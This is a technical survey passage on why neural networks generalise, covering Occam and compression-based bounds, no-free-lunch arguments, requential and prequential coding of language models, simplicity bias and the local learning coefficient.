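The Occam bound applies once somebody has a compressible network that fits the data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves that such a network exists whenever a short program generated the labels, and that the shortest such network generalises.

Their programs use whole numbers, with addition, comparisons, simple if-statements and for-loops. They translate each statement into a few layers of a ReLU network. For example, to test whether a whole number $x$ is zero, the network computes

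$$\max(0, x+1) + \max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x)$$

which is 1 when $x = 0$ and 0 for every other whole number. A for-loop becomes many identical copies of the same layers, with a switch that makes the surplus copies do nothing. The network may be enormous, but their code for networks has a symbol for "repeat this $k$ times", so the description stays short. A program with $\ell$ statements and $V$ variables, whose values never exceed $B$, becomes a network with a description length of at most a constant times $\ell^3 V^2 \log_2 B$.

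The rest of the proof resembles the derivation of the Occam bound. Two networks that disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs will agree on all $n$ training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Few enough networks have short descriptions that, with enough data, this is unlikely to happen for any pair of them. The translated program and the shortest network that fits the data both have short descriptions and agree on every training example, so they almost certainly agree on nearly all new examples too. The shortest network's expected error is at most a constant times $\ell^3 V^2 \ln B / n$.

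The main example is recognising prime numbers. The program has 11 statements and 9 variables, and its values stay below $N^2$ for inputs up to $N$. The shortest network that fits $n$ random examples has an expected error of at most a constant times $(\ln N)/n$, although nobody designed it to detect primes. Always answering "not prime" is wrong on only about one number in $\ln N$, so the bound improves on that only when $n$ is much larger than $(\ln N)^2$. The bound also hides large factors that appear in the full formula. Even if the formula's unspecified constant were 1, guaranteeing a lower error than "not prime" would take about 90 million examples for numbers up to a billion. For numbers up to $10^{18}$ it would take about 370 million, a minute fraction of the possible inputs.

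The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws and that the program produces every label without error. An extension covers noisy data. The network stores each wrong label as an exception in extra layers, so its description grows with the number of exceptions, much as the residual did in the modular addition example. The error bound is then roughly proportional to the fraction of wrong labels, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $N$.

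The most important assumption is that the learner finds the shortest network that fits the data. Chatterjee and Sudijono know of no general way to do this except brute-force search, and they prove nothing about networks trained by gradient descent. No such theorem could cover gradient descent on every short program, because some short programs compute pseudorandom functions, which gradient descent can't recover from examples. Chatterjee and Sudijono also give no way to recover the program from the network. For example, if every number in the training sample happened to be composite, the shortest network would always output 0.

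### No free lunch

Most possible labellings don't come from a short program, and no learning method works on those. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. For yes-or-no questions, if every labelling of the inputs is equally likely, every learner averages 50% on inputs it hasn't seen. This is because, whatever the training labels are, exactly half of the labellings consistent with them give "yes" for any particular new input. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove another version in their textbook, that every learner does badly on some task where another learner succeeds.

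These theorems don't contradict the Occam bound, which guarantees a low error only when a short description fits the training data. With labels chosen uniformly at random, that almost never happens. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, turn this observation into a theorem of their own. Take $n$ random labels from $C$ classes, and let a classifier assign a probability to each class. With high probability, every classifier $p$ satisfies

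$$\text{average loss in bits} \;\ge\; \log_2 C - \frac{K(p) + \text{small terms}}{n}$$

where $K(p)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. Guessing evenly costs $\log_2 C$ bits per label, so a classifier can save at most about as many bits in total as its own description contains.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks have compressible labels, unlike the uniformly random labels that the no-free-lunch theorems assume. A classifier that gives high probabilities to the correct labels can be used to compress them. The labels are compressible if the encoded labels and the classifier together take fewer bits than a plain list of the labels. They report large savings on image datasets and on most of the tabular datasets they tried, which rules out uniformly random labels with near certainty. They conclude that the theorems should have no influence on how people build real models, because the theorems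 average over all possible tasks and real tasks are not typical of that average.

### Short in which language?

Their argument shows that real labels have some structure. Whether that structure counts as "simple" depends on the language used to measure description length, a point that Sterkenburg and colleagues take from earlier work by Pedro Domingos and others.

For example, suppose a new language has a fixed table of 12,769 random numbers from 0 to 112, one for each pair in the modular addition task. It runs a Python program as usual, then adds the table's entry for that pair to the answer, wrapping round at 113. In this language, the program "always answer 0" computes the random table. A program for modular addition has to cancel the table, so it must include about 87,000 bits of corrections. A learner that chooses the shortest program fitting its data would learn addition in Python,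 but in the new language it would have to store its training answers one by one and guess the rest.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that "prefer the simpler model" has no definite meaning by itself. According to them, classical theory proves that a class of models has a small generalisation gap if it can't fit many different labellings. Newer explanations of deep learning refer to the simplicity of individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. A class with few parameters can still fit many labellings. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, $\alpha$, but can match any yes-or-no labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points if $\alpha$ is chosen well.

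Wilson answers part of this by noting that the Occam bound is valid for *every* code fixed in advance. An unsuitable code makes the bound loose but not false, so the scrambled language gives no guarantee for addition rather than a wrong one. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the task. For a particular trained network, though, a researcher can check this by compressing the network and measuring the file size. The guarantee then follows without assuming that the world is simple.

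Their objection is much stronger against the bound as an *explanation*. The proof works because there are at most $2^k$ codewords of $k$ bits, so only a few models can have short codes. It would work equally well for any other small set of models fixed in advance. Suppose someone publishes two random tables of a million bits each, and a learner only has to decide which one is correct. Neither table has a short program, but one bit is enough to specify the choice, and the learner needs only a few examples to make it. The guarantee comes from the small number of candidates. Sterkenburg and colleagues quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that the simplicity of the set's members is "only incidental".

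The choice of language is somewhat less arbitrary because changing it alters description lengths by at most a constant. An interpreter for the scrambled language takes about 87,000 bits in Python because it has to contain the random table. Ordinary programming languages have much shorter interpreters for one another. But this doesn't explain why ordinary languages suit the tasks people care about.

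Goldblum and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. In one test, they turned tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks did well, and bounds based on their compressed size accounted for most of their accuracy. This is good evidence that one preference works for many tasks. But it covers only tasks that people had already made into datasets, and Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that the way people collect and organise data may itself create simple patterns in the data.

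They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the preference built into standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, including learning from tables. The two findings are compatible, since a network can generalise on a table even when a method with different preferences does better. If Teney and colleagues are right, the useful notion of "short" depends on the kind of data.

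## How short a code real networks admit

The Occam bound turns a short code for a network into a guarantee about how it performs on new data, and a shorter code gives a stronger guarantee. Some researchers compress the finished weights, and others compress the training data from which the weights can be rebuilt. In a method from 2026, the network generates its own training data, and the code records only which samples a second network selected. This method gives by far the shortest codes, at around one bit per weight for language models.

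### Compressing the weights

Pruning deletes the weights that matter least, but the code must record which ones remain. If 100,000 of a million weights remain, recording their positions takes about 469,000 bits, and their values take another 400,000 at 4 bits each. The total is about 869,000 bits, roughly 1/37 of the original 32 million.

The best quantisation methods store a language model in 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss in performance. But the code still grows with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network with billions of weights trained on only a few data points. It must have a short description, because the random seed, the data points and the training program are enough to rebuild it. Quantisation can't produce a description that short, because it needs at least one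 bit for every weight.

Training in a subspace separates the code from the number of weights. The weights start at random values $\theta_0$ and can move only in a few random directions, the columns of a fixed matrix $P$:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

Training adjusts only the short list $w$. A pseudorandom generator can recreate $\theta_0$ and $P$ from a seed, so the file needs to contain little more than $w$. With 1,000 directions at 4 bits each, $w$ takes 4,000 bits, whatever the size of the network. However, so few directions may not be enough to reach a good network.

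These codes produced the first informative bounds for large networks. Zhou and colleagues (2019) used pruning and quantisation to bound the error of ImageNet classifiers. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tightened such bounds with subspace training, and in 2024 they extended the approach to language models, at first treating each document as one training example. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so an informative bound required compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded them.

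Counting tokens (words or word fragments) instead of documents gives far more examples. Finzi and colleagues applied this to the Pythia language models, at points in training where each model had seen about 20 tokens per weight. Models near this ratio are called compute-optimal, because it gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. For a code of $L$ bits, $D$ training tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, let $C \approx L \ln 2 / D$. With 99% confidence, a slightly smoothed version of the quantised model has an expected loss that exceeds the original's training loss by at most

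$$C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation error}$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The loss is in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, $C$ is about 0.14 for a model of any size. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the first term is about 1.5 nats and the third about 0.5. Training loss is around 2 nats, and assigning every token equal probability gives 10.8, so the bound is informative but loose. As the models grow, only the two smaller terms shrink. The guarantee applies to redrawing each next token in the training text while leaving the preceding text unchanged, so it doesn't directly cover new documents.

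Bounds like these apply to the compressed network, which people generally don't use. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) extend the guarantee to the original network. They count how often the two networks' predictions differ on a separate set of unlabelled inputs, use that count to calculate an upper limit on the disagreement rate, and add this limit to the compressed network's error bound. For a CIFAR10 classifier with a test error of 5.8%, this gave a bound of 35%.

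The compressed network in that experiment had a code of 0.03 kilobytes, or about 250 bits, but the code describes only a small adapter. Bazinet and colleagues added the adapter after training the network on half the training data, so the weights from that first stage are effectively part of the codebook. The bound permits this because it uses only data that the first stage never saw. The adapter improved the network only marginally, if at all. Training a substitute network on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, an ordinary held-out test, gave an even better bound of 17% for the original network and needed no short code.

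Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, also do without codes. They report informative bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 600 million weights. For one network with a validation error of 20%, the bound was 30%. Each bound is the training error plus a term calculated by dividing the data space into regions and counting the examples in each. This term does not depend on the network. A lookup table that stores the training answers and gets every other image wrong would therefore have an even lower bound, because it makes no training errors, yet its true error is close to 100%. The theorem can't be right as stated, because it allows the network to depend on the same data that the bound uses.

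### Compressing the labels

A prequential code sends the training labels and lets the receiver rebuild the network from them. Sender and receiver start with the same inputs, the same random weights and the same training program. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's probabilities. Both sides then train on that label, the sender encodes the second label using the updated network, and so on. If $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights after $i-1$ labels and $Q$ gives the network's probabilities, the total length is

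$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 Q_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Encoding a label takes 3.3 bits if the network gives ten classes equal probability, but only 0.15 bits if it gives the correct label 90% probability. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can finish the training and get exactly the sender's network. The sender never sends the weights, so the length of the code doesn't depend directly on how many there are.

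Blier and Ollivier showed in 2018 that this code compresses the labels and a deep network together effectively. They argued that the total must contain the network's own description length, because the receiver ends up with the network. But it also contains everything unpredictable in the data. For a language model the data are the text itself, and Qiu and colleagues split the expected length into two parts:

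$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}] = \sum_t H(X_t) + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P_t)\right]$$

Here $H(X_t)$ is the entropy of the $t$-th batch of text, $P^*$ is the true distribution and $P_t$ is the model at that step. Even with a perfect model, the code length includes the total entropy of the batches, which keeps growing after the model has stopped learning. For language models with 100 million weights and two billion training tokens, the prequential code was longer than the plain list of 32-bit weights.

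The obvious remedy is to subtract $\hat L$, the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final network. The difference, $R = L_{\text{preq}} - \hat L$, is the *prequential regret*. Finzi and colleagues used it to estimate how much information the Pythia models contain, and found that this information grows roughly as the square root of model size. Their fitted curve gives about 19 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights, which is much worse than quantisation. Extrapolated, the curve falls below 4 bits per weight between 20 and 30 billion weights.

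However, the regret is not the length of any file from which someone could recover the network. Given the network, the data may have a shorter code than the one the network's probabilities provide. In that case $\hat L$ is too large, and subtracting it underestimates the number of bits needed to describe the network.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the expected regret bounds one kind of description length from above. Their code gives short codewords to weights that the training procedure produces often as the labels vary. Nobody can write this code down for a real network, because nobody can calculate how likely training is to produce given weights.

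Their proof also requires the network to fit its training labels well enough to give them at least as much probability as they would get from an observer who knew the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues can't check this condition directly, and they expect it to fail when a network underfits or memorises heavily. If every change to the labels led to different weights, such an observer could work out the labels with certainty, and only a perfect fit would satisfy the condition. The result would then be off by at most $\hat L$ bits, which is small for a network that fits its labels almost perfectly.

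Their generalisation bound for deterministic training is less useful, because even with zero regret it can't rule out a test error of 100%. The bound splits $m+n$ examples at random into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing, and its code also has to specify the split. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. A random split puts all $n$ errors in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. This is too likely for the theorem to rule out, since it excludes only outcomes with a probability below $\frac{\delta}{2}/\binom{m+n}{m}$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability.

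The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and other settings. The regret correlated with the generalisation gap at 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. The best competing measure reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error. They found similarly strong correlations for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, though three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

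But these correlations are weak evidence that compression explains generalisation. The prequential code scores each block of labels before the network trains on it, so $L_{\text{preq}}$ is a running total of losses on new data. Subtracting the final training loss gives something very like a generalisation gap averaged over training, so we would expect it to correlate with generalisation.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final network's test loss instead of its training loss:

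$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

This *excess description length* is meant to count only information that helps with new data. Suppose a network memorises 50,000 random labels from ten classes. Its regret is about 166,000 bits or more, because the labels are unpredictable before training and take almost no bits to encode afterwards. Its excess description length is about zero if it still gives each class equal probability on new inputs, and negative if it now makes confident wrong predictions. Donoway and colleagues prove that the measure is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data.

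Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to distinguish teaching a language model a new ability from bringing out one it already has. Suppose a pretrained model can already add any fixed number modulo 113 and lacks only the number to add. One example supplies that number, which takes about 6.8 bits to specify, and later answers require no further information. Like the 250-bit adapter, those bits describe only what the model was missing. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models, and refer to a companion paper for experiments, which they say confirm that it behaves differently for new and existing abilities.

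### Recording only the teacher's choices

A prequential code specifies the exact training text, but a different sample from the same source would usually have trained the network just as well. Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, leaves out the bits that distinguish one suitable sample from another.

The method uses two models. The code describes the *student*, and the *teacher* helps to produce the code but is not part of it. Sender and receiver hold identical copies of the untrained student and share a seed for a pseudorandom generator. Each training step then goes as follows:

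1. The seed defines a numbered list of candidate batches of text, all drawn from the student's own distribution.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate, by a rule that makes the selected batch a fair sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the candidate's number, and the receiver regenerates the batch from the seed.
4. Both copies of the student train on that batch, so they stay identical.

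Suppose the student assigns equal probability to 1,024 next tokens and the teacher rules out half of them. Specifying one particular token takes 10 bits. But if any of the teacher's 512 tokens is acceptable, the sender can go down the list and take the first one the teacher allows, which is usually the first or second. Sending its position in the list takes about 2 bits on average. If the sender selects whole batches instead of single tokens, the average falls towards 1 bit per token.

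That limit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$ between the teacher $Q_t$ and the student $P_t$. If they agree completely, the first candidate is always acceptable, and the step costs only a few bits even when the text is highly unpredictable. Over $T$ steps, the expected length satisfies

$$L_{\text{req}} \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t) + 2\log_2\!\left(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)\right) + 5.21\right]$$

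With batches of over 100,000 tokens, the last two terms are negligible, so the code length is essentially the summed divergence.

The teacher trains on real text and must stay slightly ahead of the student, because a student has nothing to learn from an identical teacher, and following one that is far ahead takes many bits. In the experiments, both models had the same architecture and starting weights. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, which removes noise the student would otherwise have to track. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's current state and retrained it on real text until it regained its earlier loss. The new teacher is as good as the old one but usually closer to the student. The student is not updated during this retraining, so the retraining adds no bits to the code.

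Nobody has encoded a network this way at full batch size, because the sender would have to search through about $2^{\mathrm{KL}}$ candidates at each step. For a model with 100 million weights, a code of one bit per weight spread over 3,800 batches uses about 26,000 bits per batch, which means searching roughly $2^{26000}$ candidates. Instead, Qiu and colleagues drew each batch directly from the teacher, which produces students with the same statistics, and added up the divergences to get the code length. They estimate that, for one such model, a real message would have a 99% chance of being less than 1% longer than the calculated length. A generalisation bound requires only that a short code exists, so nobody has to produce the encoded file.

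The code also describes the student, not the teacher. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the student is an approximate copy with different weights and somewhat different outputs. The reported code lengths don't include the extra bits needed to correct those differences.

### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with 100 million weights, trained on two billion tokens, using web text in two formats and small greyscale images. It used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. The code was below 4 bits per weight on all three datasets. For compute-optimal language models it was close to 1 bit per weight, and it fell as the models grew.

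More surprisingly, the code needed to reach a given loss became shorter as the number of weights rose by two orders of magnitude, up to a billion weights for one of the text datasets. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer corrections from the teacher. Likewise, an ensemble of eight models had a shorter code than a single model with the same loss.

This is good evidence that counting weights is a poor way to measure how much a network has learned. It doesn't show that larger networks end up with simpler contents, because the comparison stops each large model early, when it matches the final loss of the smallest one. By the end of training, the large model has learned more and has a longer code. Qiu and colleagues also note that decoding a larger model takes more computation, which may account for part of the saving.

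Shorter codes tighten the bound of Finzi and colleagues. At 20 tokens per weight, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 reduces its first and third terms from about 2 nats in total to about 0.6. The actual bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy, and they improved with scale for models of up to a billion weights. For a model with 247 million weights that predicts text character by character, the bound guaranteed a gap of at most 0.26 nats per character. Qiu and colleagues add that this guaranteed gap will eventually vanish if the number of bits per weight keeps falling as a power law, but this is an extrapolation from a fit to five model sizes on each dataset.

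In another experiment they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Its training loss kept falling, but the bound's penalty for code length rose faster, so the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. They read this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. But a rising upper bound does not prove that the test loss rises. This code can also only get longer, because it keeps the bits used to teach the network something even if the network later forgets it.

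The code length also depends on the kind of data the model learns from. After one pass through five billion tokens, models trained on random or trivially repeating strings had very short codes, models trained on images had longer ones, and models trained on text had the longest. Random strings contain the most information, but a model can learn almost nothing from them that helps it predict the next one.

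### Knowledge that may not compress

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording argue against trying to understand a network's finished weights, because a network trained on a rich task stores what it has learned about the world, and the world may have no short description.

Memorised facts limit how short the description can be. A date within a given century takes about 15 bits, so the birthdays of a million unrelated people take about 15 million bits. A model that can reproduce them all has to contain that information, and no algorithm for producing dates will shorten it. The same applies to irregular verbs, place names and the plots of novels, except for any patterns they share.

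*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measures how much a model can memorise by training GPT-style models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Requential codes for compute-optimal models use far fewer bits per weight, which suggests that these models use well under their full capacity. Many current models train on far more than the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per weight and may use more of their capacity.

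Neither measurement separates facts from rules. The length of a requential code reflects everything the student learns, whether grammar or a list of capital cities. At one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights takes 125 megabytes, about the size of 250 novels in plain text. That is 32 times shorter than the original weights, but far too long to be a simple algorithm like the one that describes modular addition. The total length also keeps growing with scale, even as the number of bits per weight falls.

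This is what Lillicrap and Kording's objection predicts, but it doesn't prove them right. Every code length here is an upper limit, and a better code might be much shorter. Larger models also reach the same loss with fewer bits, so part of a small model's code must reflect inefficient learning rather than knowledge the task requires.

Even a much shorter code of this kind would not help anyone understand the network. A requential code is a list of positions in a pseudorandom sequence. A different seed would change almost every number in the list but produce a student that performs about equally well. No part of the list corresponds to a fact, a rule or a layer of the network. To find out what the student computes, a researcher would have to decode the list, which takes about as much work as training the model, and then study its millions of weights.

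## Whether training prefers simple functions

A network that can fit random labels can also fit the true labels in many ways that fail on new data. Training rarely ends at one of these memorising solutions. One proposed reason is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to compute functions with short descriptions. The bias could come from the architecture, which determines the function each setting of the weights computes. It could also come from gradient descent, the step-by-step training method.

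### Volume as a code length

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Take a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from a bell curve centred on zero, their probabilities are very uneven:

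| Function | Probability $P$ | $-\log_2 P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 27.7% | 1.9 bits |
| "Yes" if the first input is 1 | 4.8% | 4.4 bits |
| "Yes" only if both inputs are 1 | 1.5% | 6.1 bits |
| "Yes" if exactly one input is 1 | 0 | impossible for one unit |

"Always yes" is common because any large enough bias produces it, whatever the weights are. "Yes only if both" is rare because it needs a negative bias whose size the two weights exceed together but neither exceeds alone.

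The last column expresses volume as a code length. If random weights compute a function $f$ with probability $P(f)$, a code fixed in advance can give $f$ a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. The probabilities add up to 1, so Kraft's inequality holds and the Occam bound applies. A function that fills a large part of weight space has a short codeword by definition, but whether it also has a short description in an ordinary language has to be checked separately.

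If we draw random weights until they fit the training data, the probability of getting any particular function that fits is proportional to its volume. The *volume hypothesis* is that gradient descent finds these functions with roughly the same probabilities, but much faster.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used this idea to bound the error on new data. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected error $\epsilon$ of a network drawn at random from the weights that fit satisfies

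$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

If one weight setting in $2^{1000}$ fits 10,000 training examples, the error on new examples is at most about 7%. For convolutional networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated a bound of 13.4%, and the actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR10 photographs in two groups, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%. These bounds apply to trained networks only if gradient descent is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the training examples.

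### A network with seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether the functions with large volumes are simple in an independent sense. They sampled weights for a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Some functions came up many times in a sample of ten billion weight settings, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely matched a curve in which the most common function has a probability of about 1% and the $r$-th most common is $r$ times less likely.

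They measured complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which scans the string of answers and counts the new patterns it meets. Every function with a high probability had a low score. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. This agrees with a theorem from algorithmic information theory, which says that under certain conditions

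$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ is an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. The theorem doesn't prove that any bias exists. If all functions were equally improbable, the inequality could still hold. But if some functions are much more probable than others, those functions must be simple.

The pattern also appeared in a four-layer convolutional network applied to 1,000 CIFAR10 images. There, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to approximate the probabilities, and they measured complexity by how often a small change to an image changes its label.

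### How strong the bias has to be

These experiments did not settle whether simplicity bias *causes* good generalisation, because a ReLU network's bias hardly changes with the spread of its random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh networks, whose bias towards simple functions weakens as the spread grows. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was correct, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each setting.

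When the target function was simple, networks with the weaker bias made far more errors than those with the stronger bias. They typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the others learned simpler ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner that picked at random from the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. It still failed because there are so many complex functions. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the total probability is the same at every level of complexity. Suppose instead that each extra bit divides a function's probability by only 1.5. The total then grows by a third with every bit, and functions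 of 110 bits are together about three trillion times as likely as functions of 10 bits. The distribution over complexity was nearly flat for the strongly biased network but heavily tilted towards complex functions for the weakly biased one.

The spread of the starting weights could also have affected training in some other way, but Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks without looking at how training went. They multiplied the probability that random weights give complexity $K$ by the chance that the most accurate functions of that complexity would fit the training data. This prediction closely matched the range of complexities that training produced, which is good evidence that the architecture and the starting weights account for most of the effect on this small problem.

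The evidence is weaker for larger problems. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR10 images in the preprint of the same work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Test error rose with the spread of the starting weights, and random networks with a larger spread computed more complex functions. The advantage of a stronger bias towards simple functions shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels. These problems were too large for the calculation that had predicted the results with seven inputs. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity.

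### The volume around a trained network

The chance of finding a language model by drawing random weights is negligible, and Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate it in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from the trained weights and move in a straight line in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a small fixed amount, an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats. The distance moved is the radius, in that direction, of the region where the network behaves almost the same, and they use many such distances to estimate the region's volume. They measure volume as probability under the distribution used to initialise the weights, so the result is the probability of landing in the region before any training.

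For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. This corresponds to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is longer than simply listing the 32-bit weights. The true code length is almost certainly shorter. In so many dimensions, a few very long directions can contribute most of the volume of the region around the trained weights, and random directions usually miss them, so the volume is underestimated. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by favouring directions in which the loss is flatter, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. The estimate also leaves out distant settings of the weights that compute nearly the same function.

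Comparing networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" image classifier to fit its training images but do badly on a chosen set of other images. It ended up with a smaller volume, and so a longer code, than a normally trained classifier. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, and fell below the normal classifier's at about the step where the loss on the chosen images and the loss on other new images diverged strongly. The smaller final volume fits the volume hypothesis, but the poisoned network had to store extra information, so its code should be longer whatever guides ordinary training. Scherlis and Belrose say more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version of the hypothesis. They think the strongest version, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false for real networks.

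### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast such a region shrinks as the standard for inclusion gets stricter. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of the trained weights by at most $\epsilon$. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

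where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that has less influence than $\lambda$. The exponent $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*. Apart from the logarithmic factor, halving $\epsilon$ adds $\lambda$ bits to the code length $-\log_2 V(\epsilon)$.

Suppose a model has two weights and its excess loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights within tolerance form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is just $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. In general, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and smaller if the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or not at all, in some directions. It therefore measures how many weights matter, and a weight can count partially.

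Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that some two-part code for $n$ examples is about $\lambda \log n$ longer than the ideal code. They assume that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

They then tested whether $\lambda$ tracks practical compression in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each weight to one of several evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated $\lambda$, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight line.

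The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities rise during training and any two measures that grow steadily could correlate this well. The theory also predicts a straight line for the *logarithm* of the number of values, and a relationship that is linear in the number itself can look linear in the logarithm only over a narrow range. In addition, the theory concerns very small increases in loss, whereas an increase of 0.5 nats cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40%. Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers approximated weight matrices by products of smaller ones, $\lambda$ mostly tracked compressibility, but the relationship levelled off late in training for the largest model. The results were more complicated when they added equally strong noise to every weight.

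Nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates depend on the settings of the estimation method. Scherlis and Belrose found that their region around Pythia 31M shrank as if every weight mattered. They suggest this happened because they required similar predictions instead of similar loss, or because of how they measured volume.

In both studies, the language models generally became more complex as they trained. Simplicity bias can therefore mean, at most, that training adds little more complexity than is needed to fit the data, not that it keeps making a network simpler.

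### Architecture and gradient descent

If the architecture is responsible for the bias towards simple functions, methods that ignore gradients should generalise too. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with "Guess and Check", which draws random weights until they fit the training data. On the very simple tasks where this is feasible, the networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues report in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that the result holds with a different loss function but disappears when the standard architecture is replaced with one that lacks the bias. Some weights in the standard architecture fit the training data but generalise poorly, but random draws rarely find them.

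Valle Pérez and colleagues compared random sampling with gradient descent on their seven-input network. Two variants of gradient descent most often found the same functions that random sampling was likely to find, though with some scatter. They left out plain gradient descent because it did not fit all the training answers.

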